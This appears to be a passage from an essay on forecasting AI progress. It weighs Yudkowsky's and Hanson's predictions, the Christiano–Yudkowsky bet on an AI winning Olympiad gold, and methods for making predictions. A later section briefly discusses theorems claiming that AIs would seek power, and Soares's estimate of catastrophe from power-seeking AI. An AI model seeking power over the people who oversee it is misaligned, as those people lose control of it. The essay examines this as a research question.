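Two of Yudkowsky's mistakes are closely related to the width of mind design space, which was a poor guide to what people would build. He expected the many different architectures that researchers were proposing to remain a barrier. He also thought that even if two AIs had the same architecture, the ideas of an apple they each formed would effectively be in different languages. Hanson answered that most new technologies begin in a great variety of forms and then settle on one. Researchers did largely settle on the transformer, though the space of possible designs was as wide as ever. People can even average the weights of two image generators that share an architecture and most of their training, and get a working model.

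Yudkowsky also estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. No later event has refuted this, because it is a claim about what is possible. Events did count against his expectation that algorithms would matter much more than computing power. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months, and according to the review, this growth produced most of the improvement.

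GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view of generality over Hanson's, but Yudkowsky admitted that it was also simpler and more general than the systems he had been defending. He too had overestimated how much special machinery general ability requires. The direction of his error fits his view that people think abilities are more separate than they are, but its size is a reason to be careful about trusting his account of machinery he can't explain.

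In a second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that his old argument for self-improving AI, which had distracted him from simple scaling, was correct but about the wrong subject. He compared his mistake to that of a startup that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write its app. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on an unstated and false premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

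An argument about mind design space can fail in the same way. Some possible AGI may be superb at proving theorems but have no research taste. That possibility may still have little bearing on the AGIs that companies build, because they may find it easier to start with human text.

### Theorem provers and the Olympiad

In early 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that good theorem proving, like good programming, was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". He added that any need to specify "good" versions only showed how vague the remaining barriers were.

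Soares gave no date, test or probability, so his claim holds on some readings and fails on others. Theorem provers are now very good by most standards, yet experts have still rejected research papers written by AI agents, which could mean the gap was wider than a hair's breadth. But a prover that solves 2 of 68 open problems may not yet be good in Soares's sense, or the little more than a year since AI reached Olympiad gold may count as a hair's breadth in the history of AI.

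He was right that strong provers would not all be narrow. Some are narrow. By 2024, a system built for Olympiad geometry had solved 27 of a set of 30 problems, while human gold medallists averaged 25.9. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says OpenAI claimed to have won gold with a model that used only general-purpose techniques and was not built for the Olympiad. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet.

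That contest also settled a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky said it was at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 under his rules.

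In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The software developer Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. According to a comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on whether an AI would reach this standard resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

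An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third, because Yudkowsky thought the gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's share would have risen only to about 52 per cent, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 per cent. Christiano set out this scoring in advance, but he agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's trust by much less, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

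Yudkowsky did better, but his forecast of 16 per cent still implied that a gold medal was unlikely. One commenter gave 30 per cent, and another found a public betting market at 58 per cent and thought this was far too high. Christiano was more confident that the hardest problem would remain out of reach, and he was right. He had thought gold was more likely than a solution to that problem because Olympiad problems vary in how well they suit machines, so an AI with four chances might get a favourable set of questions.

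The result is weak evidence about which research abilities occur together. Christiano wrote beforehand that it wouldn't reveal much about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They had looked for questions that would distinguish their views more clearly but failed to agree on any.

### Methods that still work

Yudkowsky advises asking what a mind will do as a result of its particular parts. He used this method well against Cyc, by proposing to replace every English word in an AI with a meaningless symbol and see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, because its skill doesn't depend on the word "bishop". Cyc would lose almost everything it seemed to know about the world, which suggested to him that most of the knowledge had been in the minds of the people reading its output.

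We can learn from the parts of a system even when we don't know the purpose of the whole. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer from the cables that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Neural networks are harder to interpret than cables, but we do know what data and rewards produced them. If no reward ever depended on choosing a good problem, that is a specific reason to doubt that a network can choose one, and a better reason than a general feeling that machines lack taste.

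Proofs are the most reliable method where they apply, because they cover designs that nobody has imagined. Turing's result about the halting problem, for example, will hold for every future program. But a theorem is about a mathematical model, and a real AI may not fit that model. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher Thorstad, sets out five challenges to theorems meant to show that AIs with many different goals would seek power, and examines two of the underlying models in detail. A theorem about research abilities would need the same scrutiny. The no-free-lunch theorem, for example, is correct, but it averages over worlds in which no scientist could learn anything.

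Where there is no proof, people can divide a prediction into conditional claims and give a probability for each. Soares did this in 2021, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his response to a report on the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith had put the chance at about 5 per cent, using three steps. Soares gave the steps 85, 95 and 95 per cent, each assuming the ones before it:

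0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about much more than details, as the gap between 5 and 77 per cent shows. Soares gave his lowest number to the step in which people are able to build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070, so this was where he saw most of the hope. He told Carlsmith that the odds would be much better if AGI came later. He also warned that this way of calculating can produce numbers that are too low, because people who split an event into many stages often forget that the later stages become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

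The same method works for lopsided AGI. Someone might give a 70 per cent chance that the first AGI will start from human text, a 60 per cent chance that developers will then train it mainly on checkable tasks, and a 50 per cent chance that its judgement will lag far behind as a result. This path to a lopsided AGI has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. A critic who thinks that judgement improves along with skill at proofs can dispute only the last number.

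Stating forecasts in advance makes it harder to remember only one's successes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had to extract its predictions from 700 pages of debate, and it advises readers to ignore anyone who claims a great record without naming specific predictions. How good a record looks also depends on which predictions are counted. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* aimed to highlight the negative side of Yudkowsky's record, so it can't show how often he was right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged both debaters on one document, which makes it harder to pick convenient examples.

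A forecaster should also say in advance what the result will mean. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published just before the 2025 contest, tried to separate results that would only create excitement from those from which we would learn something.

Even when a forecast is clear, its outcome settles only the specific question it was about. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers, John McCarthy and Allen Newell, that no computer would beat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet, but that one game in the same match was the first a computer had ever won against a master. Deep Blue beat the world champion 19 years later. Levy was right about the ten years he bet on, but his win didn't prove that computers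 could never play great chess.

A useful forecast would cover two research abilities at once. Someone might predict that by the end of 2028 an AI will solve 30 of the 68 Erdős problems within Epoch AI's limits, but that experts will still reject most of its papers on open-ended questions. If the AI solved the problems and experts accepted its papers too, this would count in favour of a common core, but if they still rejected most of the papers, the two abilities would look more separate than Yudkowsky expects.
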